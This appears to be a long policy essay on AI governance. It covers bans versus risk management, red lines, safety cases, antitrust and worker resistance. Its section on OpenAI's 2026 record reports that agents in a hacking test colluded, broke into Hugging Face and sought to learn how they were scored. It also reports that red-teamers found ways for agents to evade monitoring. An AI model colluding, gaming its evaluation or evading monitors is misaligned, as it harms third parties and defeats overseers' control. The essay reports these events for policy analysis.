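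Finding a program's bias does not help if the program is built to assess the wrong thing. In an article from Boston University, the legal scholar Okidegbe makes this point about software that advises judges on bail. The software is supposed to protect public safety but ignores how jailing someone can harm public safety. Judges have traditionally tended to release a woman who is the main carer of a young child. A program could treat every defendant alike and still leave out what happens to the child. Okidegbe does not think algorithms are inherently bad, and a developer could try to add the missing harms. But the example shows that human decisions can include considerations worth keeping.

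Lobel's method is least helpful for live facial recognition, because no human process does the same job. No police officer could compare everyone on a street with 250 wanted people, let alone 25,000. Scale is a benefit when it brings AI that reads medical scans to a rural hospital, but Selinger and Hartzog fear it in police cameras.

Refusers who think the police have no right to track peaceful protesters reject the comparison itself. Many people think a government does something worse when it violates someone's rights than when it fails to prevent an equal harm, which is why courts do not let police torture a suspect to solve another crime. Weighing harms looks natural in Sunstein's cases because they mostly have deaths or injuries on both sides. Someone who gives rights this greater weight can accept everything he says about arsenic and still want to ban the cameras.

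### One model serves many purposes

General-purpose AI is harder for lawmakers to separate into dangerous and useful kinds than physical technology such as landmines and tractors. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) points out that tools for discovering medicines can also help design chemical weapons. He found that early European and American proposals dealt poorly with models that perform many tasks. The EU later added separate rules for these models.

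Hacking shows the problem, since a programmer who can find a flaw to repair it can also find one to attack. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

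Moonshot refused part of a system while building the rest. It had a particular reason to do this during training, because Kimi is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Moonshot cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot block dangerous requests the way a company that runs its own chatbot can. Safeguards added to such models can also be weak. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired may be harder than removing its safeguards.

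The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model remained far better at hacking than its predecessor. This is probably because much of the skill comes from being good at programming. If so, a law against training on cyberattack material would have allowed this model, while a law against models that can hack would have banned most of the best programming assistants.

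A legislator can avoid this difficulty by banning a use. A law can forbid police to scan a crowd for faces without defining which models can recognize a face, and the EU's Article 5 mostly works this way. The difficulty of definition is therefore a small problem for refusers who object to particular uses, but a more serious one for those who want to ban a capability.

Supporters of refusal can reply that if nobody can separate a model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones, that may be a reason to refuse the whole model. McQuillan and the opponents of superintelligence would both accept this, for different reasons. Risk managers also need definitions, since a law that imposes duties on "high-risk" systems has to specify which systems count. But mistakes in those definitions usually do less harm. A company whose system is wrongly classified as high-risk has to do some unnecessary testing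 but keeps its product, which it would lose under a mistaken ban.

### Early rules rest on little information

Regulators know little about what a new technology will do. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, therefore recommends that they plan to change their rules as they learn. They would review each rule at set intervals, compare its results with their expectations, and revise it. The paper also considers how people react to rules, for example by evading them. It advises regulators to prepare for harms they fail to prevent instead of relying on prevention alone.

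An article in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, goes further and proposes laws that change automatically. For example, a legislature could pass a law today that imposes stricter rules on driverless lorries if they crash more often than lorries with human drivers. Legislators would not have to predict the crash rate, and companies would know the consequences in advance.

Thierer, a longstanding critic of technology regulation, takes the argument about information furthest. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that designers improve products by learning how they fail, so a government that forbids trials also prevents discoveries that would make products safer. He adds that early rules can miss the real danger because nobody has seen it yet. He wants governments to allow most AI by default and rely on lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection when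 something goes wrong.

This method works when mistakes are small and people can correct them. Improving the software later does not undo a wrongly arrested man's night in jail, and he never agreed to be part of the test. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

Thierer concedes that precaution is justified in some cases, including when harms are catastrophic or irreversible. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify and says police use of certain profiling algorithms may too. Kolt wants regulators to give worst cases more weight when they compare costs and benefits. Arbel and his colleagues favour precaution and would regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, although they insist that theirs "is not a luddite argument". Many defenders of risk management therefore agree with refusers that some harms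 are too serious for trial and error, but disagree with them about which systems could cause those harms.

Adaptive regulation also depends on governments updating their rules, which they rarely do. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. He uses the figure to argue against early regulation, but it is an equally good argument against permitting a system now and promising to tighten the rules later.

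Governments may revise their rules for reasons other than new evidence. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes campaigners' fears that the EU would weaken the AI Act under American pressure, and observes that regulation always reflects political bargaining. Refusers can add that once a system is in place, its owners and users will lobby to keep it, which makes early permission harder to reverse than it looks.

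Adaptation does not have to start with permitting a system. A moratorium can also be adaptive if officials use the time to study the system and set a date for deciding. Much of the dispute is about who should bear the risk while the system's effects are uncertain, the people who might benefit from it or the people it might hurt.

### Duties reach systems that bans never will

A program that ranks job applicants is unlikely to be on any list of banned technologies, but it may affect far more people than an emotion detector in a school. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on the makers of such programs instead of banning them. A policy made only of bans would not protect the people these programs might harm.

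Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence would justify controls. He also quotes a list by the legal scholar Richard Stewart of four meanings of precaution. Applied to hiring software, they would lead to very different rules:

| Version of precaution | What it could mean for hiring software |
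|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A regulator may act before anyone has proved discrimination |
| Keep a margin of safety | The permitted error rate is well below the level at which studies find harm |
| Require the best available technology | Makers must use the least biased method available, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibit | Nobody may use the software unless its makers show that there is no appreciable risk |

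Refusers answer that duties that apply widely often demand little. Under the AI Act, for instance, most makers of such software will check their own work. A certificate may also make a bad system look respectable. An employer who uses certified software to reject applicants can tell them that the software passed.

Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) argue in *The AI Red Line Challenge* that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in "no go". They point out that ordinary safety agencies regularly ban products. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the FDA has banned powdered medical gloves. The Biden administration also issued guidance telling federal agencies to stop using certain AI systems that failed to meet minimum practices.

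A legislature can ban a few AI systems and impose duties on the rest, as the EU has done, so the two policies are more compatible than the disagreement between their supporters suggests. They conflict mainly when politicians offer duties in place of a ban. For example, the New Orleans ordinance would have let police use live facial recognition if they reported on it. That would have been a defeat for people who wanted no live recognition at all, however good the reports were.

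### Red lines, licences and safety cases

Several proposals try to combine an absolute limit with ordinary risk management. The simplest is a red line, a clear rule that prohibits the worst cases within a wider framework for managing risk. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

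*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes two kinds of red line. Red lines for uses prohibit people from using AI for purposes such as mass surveillance, while red lines for behaviours require developers to ensure that their systems never do certain things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, even if a user asks. Punishment after the event may deter misuse, but it is useless against a permanent loss of human control, so the essay argues that developers should prove in advance that their systems will not cross the behavioural lines.

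Here too, some lines are hard to define. The essay's example is "power-seeking", since an AI system that asks for more computing power may just need it to finish a task. Unauthorised self-copying is easier to define because inspectors can identify the act. For difficult lines, the essay suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them.

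A developer could supply the proof in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Operators in other dangerous industries already write them. To support a claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training, for example, an AI company would divide the claim into parts, such as how the computers are connected and who can change the connections, and give test results or records for each. A reviewer would then look for gaps. Under the companies' older frameworks, if tests found no dangerous abilities in a model, it needed no further safeguards against them. With a safety case, the company has to show that the model is safe even when tests find no such abilities.

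A safety case becomes a licence if someone outside the company can reject it. The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale, whom Lobel quotes as an example of the approach she opposes, would make some AI systems unlawful by default. Before using such a system, its developers would have to show that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose was legitimate. A test of performance alone would not cover its purpose.

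How strict this approach is depends on what happens when a developer cannot show that its system is safe. The essay says developers probably cannot prove that today's large language models will stay behind a red line. It still wants regulators to set the standard according to what people need, as they do for nuclear power, and to make developers who fall short rework their systems. Applied strictly, this rule would stop much frontier AI development until somebody learned how to prove that it was safe. That is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, although the rule's supporters present it as risk management. If a regulator instead accepted the best argument a company could manage, the system would be very different, even if it were still called risk management.

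### OpenAI's record in 2026

OpenAI had a framework, danger thresholds and a testing programme before 2026, so its experience that year is a useful test of how well a frontier company can manage risks. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

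The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. Risk management depends on such tests, and this one harmed another company. Supporters of risk management can reply that laboratories also handle dangerous viruses to study them, and that the remedy is better containment. Those who favor refusal can answer that nobody asked Hugging Face whether it accepted the risk.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown, pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet,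 OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During the second pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

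These events are evidence that risk management can stop work at a frontier company, at least for a while. OpenAI halted expensive training twice without a court order. It also let outsiders look for faults. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could have avoided the company's monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, which is the kind of learning that advocates of adaptive regulation hope for.

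The same record shows how much depended on OpenAI, which set the danger threshold and decided when to stop and when to start again. Each pause followed a failure, and the second failure came only weeks after the first pause. OpenAI has since released Astra. That may have been reasonable, given the new safeguards, but no outside body had the power to block the release. There is also no way to tell how many incidents the company's framework prevented, because no similar company worked without one.

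California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The Straits Times reported that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". The suit adds an outsider who can impose a penalty, which OpenAI's own risk management framework lacks.

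Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. If Bonta is right, a more careful company could have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI managed the risk badly. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That explanation may help OpenAI in court, but it is more worrying than Bonta's. If every laboratory has the problem and none has solved it, refusers have a stronger reason to ask why any of them should keep building.

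## Laws to break up corporate control of AI

Many refusers doubt that a decision not to build an AI system can last while the companies that want to build it control the computing power, the data and much of the lobbying. They therefore also want laws against concentrated power. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes several ways large companies can override other people's choices.

Companies can add AI to products their customers already depend on. In January 2025 Google put its Gemini assistant into the business versions of its office software and raised the price, so customers who had declined to buy the AI features began paying for them anyway. Companies also influence research. AI Now says corporate laboratories dominate the leading machine-learning conferences, and thinks this steers the field towards methods that suit the companies with the most data and computing power.

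The same power can obstruct legislators. A 2025 Virginia bill would have required data centres to report their water and energy use every quarter. AI Now attributes the bill's defeat to objections about national security. This explanation is partly an inference, because legislators dropped the bill without discussing it on the record, and AI Now relied on the wording of a similar state senate bill.

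People can share these worries and still like some AI products. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can want to cut OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, much as a nineteenth-century farmer could depend on the railway and resent its monopoly. AI Now thinks the public has spent too long asking "if ChatGPT is useful or not", when it should be asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

Refusal sometimes succeeds without any change in who holds power. The EU prohibited nine practices and Milwaukee's police chief halted facial recognition while every large AI company stayed intact. But those restrictions did little harm to the largest companies. A law against the biggest general-purpose models would threaten those companies' main investment, so AI Now's argument is more convincing for such a law.

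### What antitrust lawsuits have achieved

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give the fullest legal account of how governments could reduce this power. They put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80% to 95% and found that cloud computing is also highly concentrated.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust lawsuits can deal with corporate control of AI. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but not simply to be one, so the government has to wait for misconduct and then prove it, one company at a time. Judges have also narrowed many of the relevant legal rules over the past 40 years. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust enforcement but add rules that apply in advance to everyone in a market.

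Three recent cases support their doubts. None was about a monopoly in AI, but all three involved companies that build it.

| Case | Filed | Did the company break the law? | Did the judge order a break-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Yes (August 2024) | No (September 2025) |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Yes (April 2025) | No (September 2026) |
| Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | No (November 2025) | No |

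In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused and let the payments continue, but he banned exclusive deals, including those for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

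The advertising case concerned the software that sells ad space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its tool for managing ad space if they wanted full access to its dominant ad exchange. The government wanted Google to sell parts of this business. Brinkema ordered Google to change how the business operates but called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

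The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, lost its case against Meta outright. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. After Brinkema's decision, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the two agencies' record on breaking up large technology companies at 0–3, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

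Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both Google judges let the company keep the tools they recognised it had used against competitors. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. He cites a Supreme Court decision that called divestiture, the forced sale of a business, the "most effective" antitrust remedy and held that hardship to the company did not justify withholding it.

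The judges had practical reasons for caution. Google estimates that its advertising exchange handles 55 million requests a second, and many websites depend on it for income. The Justice Department replied that if Google kept the whole system, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways too hard to detect. A judge who leaves a company intact therefore has to supervise it, possibly for years. This prospect does not seem to have worried investors. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it from a breakup* (2026) reports that the share price of Google's parent company rose 45% in the year after Mehta's ruling.

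Competition from AI products helped Google in the search case, because Mehta thought it had made Google's search monopoly less secure. AI Now drew nearly the opposite lesson from the hearings. It took OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome as evidence that even a leading AI company needs a technology giant's route to customers. Both can be right, because a company can compete with Google for users while depending on Google or a similar company to reach them.

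Both sides have appealed in the Google search case. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), enforcers asked an appeals court in July to overturn the part of Mehta's ruling that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states in the case argued that Google would otherwise stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it simply competed well. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government sued, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and became one of the world's most valuable companies.

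### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control lets a government act earlier, by stopping one company from buying another if the purchase would substantially reduce competition. It can apply to any layer of the industry. In the United States, the FTC or the Justice Department asks a court to block the deal. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can prohibit a deal themselves.

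For example, the FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company that designs processors, and Nvidia gave up two months later. AI Now notes that Arm then went public and did better than analysts expected. That weakens the common claim that a smaller technology company needs a giant to buy it.

Most purchases have gone through. Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, according to a congressional committee that Vaheesan cites. American companies do not have to notify the government in advance of deals below certain thresholds. AI Now says this spared several AI deals from scrutiny, including OpenAI's purchase of Rockset, a database company.

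Partnerships are harder to police than mergers because nobody buys a whole company. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to spend $800 million of it on the investor's computers. The cloud company gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its stake in the developer. It may also learn about the developer's plans, and the developer will find it harder to switch to another cloud provider.

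In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found terms including commitments by the AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition, but the study was not an enforcement action and did not change any of the agreements.

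Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company at least "material influence" over another, or that raises existing influence to control. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review and the CMA had no power to decide whether the partnership was good for competition.

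In the Google search case, the Justice Department initially proposed making Google give up its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025. AI Now still regards the proposal as a useful precedent. It wants governments to ban hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, from investing in or partnering with AI companies that compete with them. A milder version would require advance approval instead, and would also cover deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff rather than buying the start-up.

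Such a ban would cut off an important source of money for new developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on cloud companies to pay for their early large models. Antitrust reformers who hope for more competitors have to explain who would fund them. Many refusers would welcome the shortage of money, because developers would then train fewer large models.

### Structural separation

A structural separation rule forbids a company to own two linked businesses, however well it behaves. This prevents conflicts of interest, so nobody has to catch the company acting on one. For example, some American railway companies also owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of independent mines, which had no other way to get their coal to market. In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves.

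AI Now proposes several separations for AI. They concern foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

| Proposed rule | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not compete in foundation models | Google would have to choose between Gemini and its cloud business |
| Large technology companies must spin off their cloud businesses | Amazon Web Services would become independent of Amazon |
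| Foundation-model companies may not enter other AI markets | OpenAI could sell access to its models but perhaps not its own coding assistant |
| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia could not have agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic |

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that separation would lead to more new products. A company that owns both a model and an application built on it has a reason to give other applications worse access to the model, which leaves customers with fewer applications to choose from. Separation would remove that reason, but it would not add competitors within a layer, and Nvidia would still dominate the market for AI chips.

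A judge can order a company that has broken antitrust law to separate its businesses, but the Google cases show how reluctant judges are to do so. A general rule for the AI industry would need a statute, and Congress has not passed one. A poorly drafted statute could also let owners escape it. Under the railway law, the Supreme Court held in 1909 that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares. A law that made Google sell its model business but let it invest in Anthropic would have a similar gap, which is why AI Now also wants to restrict partnerships.

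### Duties like those on utilities

A government can also regulate how a powerful company treats its customers without breaking it up. An electricity company generally has to serve everyone in its area on published terms, and a regulator often sets its prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would adapt these duties to AI. For instance, a cloud company might have to offer similar customers the same terms and make it practical for them to switch providers.

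The duties would mainly affect cloud companies and the developers of foundation models, because other businesses have to build on what they sell. AI Now's version would also stop a cloud company from studying a customer's data to create a competing product. Congress could impose such duties by statute, and Narechania and Sitaraman think regulators could probably introduce some of them under existing law.

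An example shows what a non-discrimination duty has to overcome. Suppose a cloud company spends $60 to supply a certain amount of computing and rents it to an independent AI developer for $100. Turning that computing into a service would cost either of them another $20.

- The developer has to charge its customers at least $120.
- The cloud company can offer the same service for $110 and still make $30.

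The cloud company would have made $40 by renting the computing to the developer, so it gives up $10 on each sale. That could be worthwhile if it drives the developer out of business.

A non-discrimination rule would make the cloud company charge its own AI division $100 too. The division would then lose $10 on each sale, but the company would still make $30, because the $100 only moves from one of its accounts to another. A regulator would therefore also have to inspect the division's accounts and stop it from selling below cost. Structural separation avoids this work because the AI business would have different shareholders, who would bear the loss and have no reason to accept it.

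#### Europe's experience

The EU has gone furthest with rules of this kind. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, and forbids several ways of favouring their own services. In April 2025 the European Commission issued the first fines under the act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, neither of which concerned AI. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Designating them would extend the act's duties to cloud services that AI developers depend on.

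Since September 2025, a separate law, the Data Act, has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. From January 2027, it will also ban them from charging for the move. An AI developer that started on Microsoft's cloud will find it easier to leave, although this does not help much if the other large clouds are just as expensive.

The Commission also uses traditional competition law. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology, the business at issue in Brinkema's court. It had earlier suggested that only a forced sale would solve the problem, but it let Google propose a remedy first. In November Google offered changes that did not include a break-up.

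Europe's most direct intervention in AI concerns WhatsApp. Meta adopted a policy that would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the service but keep its own assistant. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in December 2025, and the European Commission told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to take similar interim measures. Regulators can impose such measures before a long investigation ends, which addresses one of Narechania and Sitaraman's complaints about antitrust law. But success in this case would mean more chatbots on WhatsApp, which a refuser would see as a drawback.

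#### Does the model layer still need such rules?

Rules written for a concentrated industry could become pointless if competitors appeared without the rules' help. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or beat those of the American giants with a fraction of their resources. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more recent example of a strong model that anyone can download.

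Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated part of this objection. Open models can increase competition between models, but their users still need chips and usually rent them from a cloud company. Large companies have also used open software to strengthen their positions. This is a good argument for strict rules on chips and cloud computing, but a weaker one for strict rules on model developers, whose customers now have more alternatives than in 2024.

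### The Zero Trust programme

Separation and utility duties would change who can build AI and on what terms, but neither would stop anyone from building a particular system. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance*, published in 2023 with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and EPIC, combines limits on corporate power with refusal. The name reflects the view that policy cannot safely rely on companies' benevolence. The programme's three principles are to enforce existing laws vigorously, adopt simple bright-line rules, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

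AI Now's 2025 list of possible prohibitions is broader than the EU's. It would ban the use of AI to detect emotions, deny health insurance claims or replace teachers in state schools, and would ban companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. The ban on detecting emotions would apply everywhere, while the EU's covers only workplaces and schools.

The burden of proof matters most for systems that are not on the list. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the available studies are inconclusive about whether it discriminates. In most places the company can keep selling it until a regulator or an applicant proves harm. Under Zero Trust, the company could not sell it on the basis of those studies. Drug companies already work under a similar rule. AI Now would also require independent testing and give councils of the people a system affects a say in whether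 it is used at all.

AI Now prefers bright-line rules to audits partly because it thinks audits strengthen the largest companies. The burden of proof it wants to place on companies could do the same, because Google can afford years of testing and a large legal department, while a start-up may not. A legislature could reduce the problem by demanding more proof for riskier systems or by paying for the tests. Refusers who mainly want fewer systems might accept the loss of some start-ups more readily than antitrust reformers would.

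The programme also includes a way to dismantle AI that a company built improperly. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading customers about its use of facial recognition and of keeping photographs it had promised to delete. The settlement made Everalbum delete the photographs and the models it had trained on its users' pictures. If it had only had to delete the photographs, the company could have kept most of the benefit of the data. But Everalbum was small, and a court might hesitate to destroy a model that millions of people rely on.

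Neither Congress nor any state has adopted the whole programme. Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills in 2025 against setting prices or wages by algorithm. New York passed a weaker law that makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Even stronger laws would be difficult to enforce. In January 2025, AI Now knew of only two federal agencies with the technical staff to investigate AI systems, and the government significantly reduced both teams in the following months.

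### Ending subsidies

Governments also help pay for the concentration that AI Now opposes. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment or electricity, and cities and counties reduce the centres' property taxes. In Oregon, Amazon's subsidies reached $1 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First. AI Now wants states to repeal these tax breaks or limit them to a fixed sum for each permanent job.

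A limit per job would be severe because data centres employ few people once construction ends. A centre with 50 permanent workers and a $100 million tax exemption costs the public $2 million a job. If a state allowed $50,000 a job, the exemption would shrink to $2.5 million.

A state legislature can end a subsidy without proving misconduct or defining what counts as AI, and companies remain free to build. Ending subsidies also attracts unusual allies, since free-market groups dislike tax breaks for large companies too. But each state fears losing investment to its neighbours. In 2025 Minnesota ended its tax exemption for data centres' electricity but extended the one for their equipment. That July, Congress instead let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, from their taxable income in the first year. Some residents have tried to stop construction of data centres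 altogether.

### Publicly owned AI

A government can compete with private companies instead of restricting them. Narechania and Sitaraman recommend "public options", such as publicly owned computing that researchers and small companies could use at a fair price. They compare this to a utility that others can build on. They also suggest cooperatives, which are businesses owned by their users. For example, a group of hospitals might jointly own a model for reading scans.

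A US government commission led by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, promoted the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2021 and warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened the country's competitiveness. By the time a pilot began in January 2024, the project depended on donations from the same industry. Amazon provided cloud credits for at least 20 projects, OpenAI pledged $1 million in credits, and Nvidia offered $24 million in computing, some of it in data centres belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. AI Now grants that the pilot helped more than 300 researchers and others, but thinks it did nothing to reduce concentrated power.

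States have started their own computing projects. New York's Empire AI combines more than $400 million of public and private money to provide computing for seven research institutions. In September 2025, California passed a law that set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the law did not fund the cluster.

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public AI model that anyone can download, along with details of its training data. They trained it on a public supercomputer instead of a commercial cloud, but they still depended on Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, for the supercomputer's chips.

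#### More of what refusers reject?

Refusers can object that a public option adds more AI to what private companies already produce. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion adjustable values, and training it on about 15 trillion fragments of text took more than six times the computing that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Public ownership of the data centre does nothing for someone who opposes large-scale AI because of its electricity use or because nobody can control a superintelligence.

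AI Now largely accepts this objection. It argues that any public project built on today's large-scale methods will strengthen the biggest companies. It would instead spend the money on research that the market neglects, including work that does not involve AI, and none of it on military projects. It also wants public agencies to employ experts who can ask whether AI is the right tool.

These conditions make public AI acceptable to some refusers but not others. People who oppose particular uses could support a computing centre that helped forecast hurricanes and refused facial recognition work. McQuillan would still object to its scale. People who fear state surveillance may see no benefit in public ownership, because other agencies could take over the system, as the ACLU of Louisiana warned in New Orleans.

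Public ownership gives voters some say over which projects to refuse. A public computing centre can publish a list of uses it will not support, and residents can vote out officials who ignore the list. They have no such power over a private cloud company. But officials may want the jobs, prestige or surveillance that AI offers, and a later government can rewrite the list.

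## Organised resistance by workers, residents and local governments

Antitrust cases, separation laws and public computing centres need the support of a judge, a legislature or an agency. Many refusers also act more directly by withholding something an AI company needs. Its engineers can decline the work, employees elsewhere can bargain over whether their bosses use its products, and a town can deny it a building permit.

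These methods interrupt AI at different stages. A union contract usually limits how an employer uses a finished system. Engineers can stop a project during development, at least at their own company. A denied data centre permit takes effect even earlier, because it restricts the computing power available to train and run models for any purpose.

### Union contracts

American employers have to bargain with a recognized union over pay and working conditions, and a signed contract binds them until it expires. If an employer breaks it, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator. Members' main leverage during bargaining is the threat of a strike.

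The best-known contracts on AI came out of Hollywood in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, partly because its members feared that studios would generate rough scripts with a chatbot and hire writers to fix them, which often pays less than writing an original script. Under the agreement, AI output did not count as literary or source material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, but writers could use it if the studio agreed. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts.

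In 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won an agreement that studios must get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and pay for its use. Its video game performers then struck for about 11 months before winning similar terms in 2025, including the right to suspend consent during a strike, which lets them stop companies from using their replicas to generate new material while they are striking.

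These contracts give workers an enforceable way to say no, which refusers think most people affected by AI lack. But they restrict particular uses and do not stop anyone from building a model. They also bind only the companies that sign them, so a studio with no union contract could make a film entirely with AI. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

### Employees who refuse the work

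Most technology workers lack union contracts, so they have relied on petitions, resignations and publicity. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it later withdrew. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

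In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins to protest a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company fired about 50 people and kept the contract. The protesters' leverage depended on how much it would cost to replace them, and a company of Google's size can easily afford to replace 50 people. That leverage will shrink further if AI tools take over more of the programming.

Protest can work better when outsiders supply evidence. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had already spent more than a year protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and several had been fired. In September, after a review supported parts of the report, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.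 According to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

### Vetoes and people's councils

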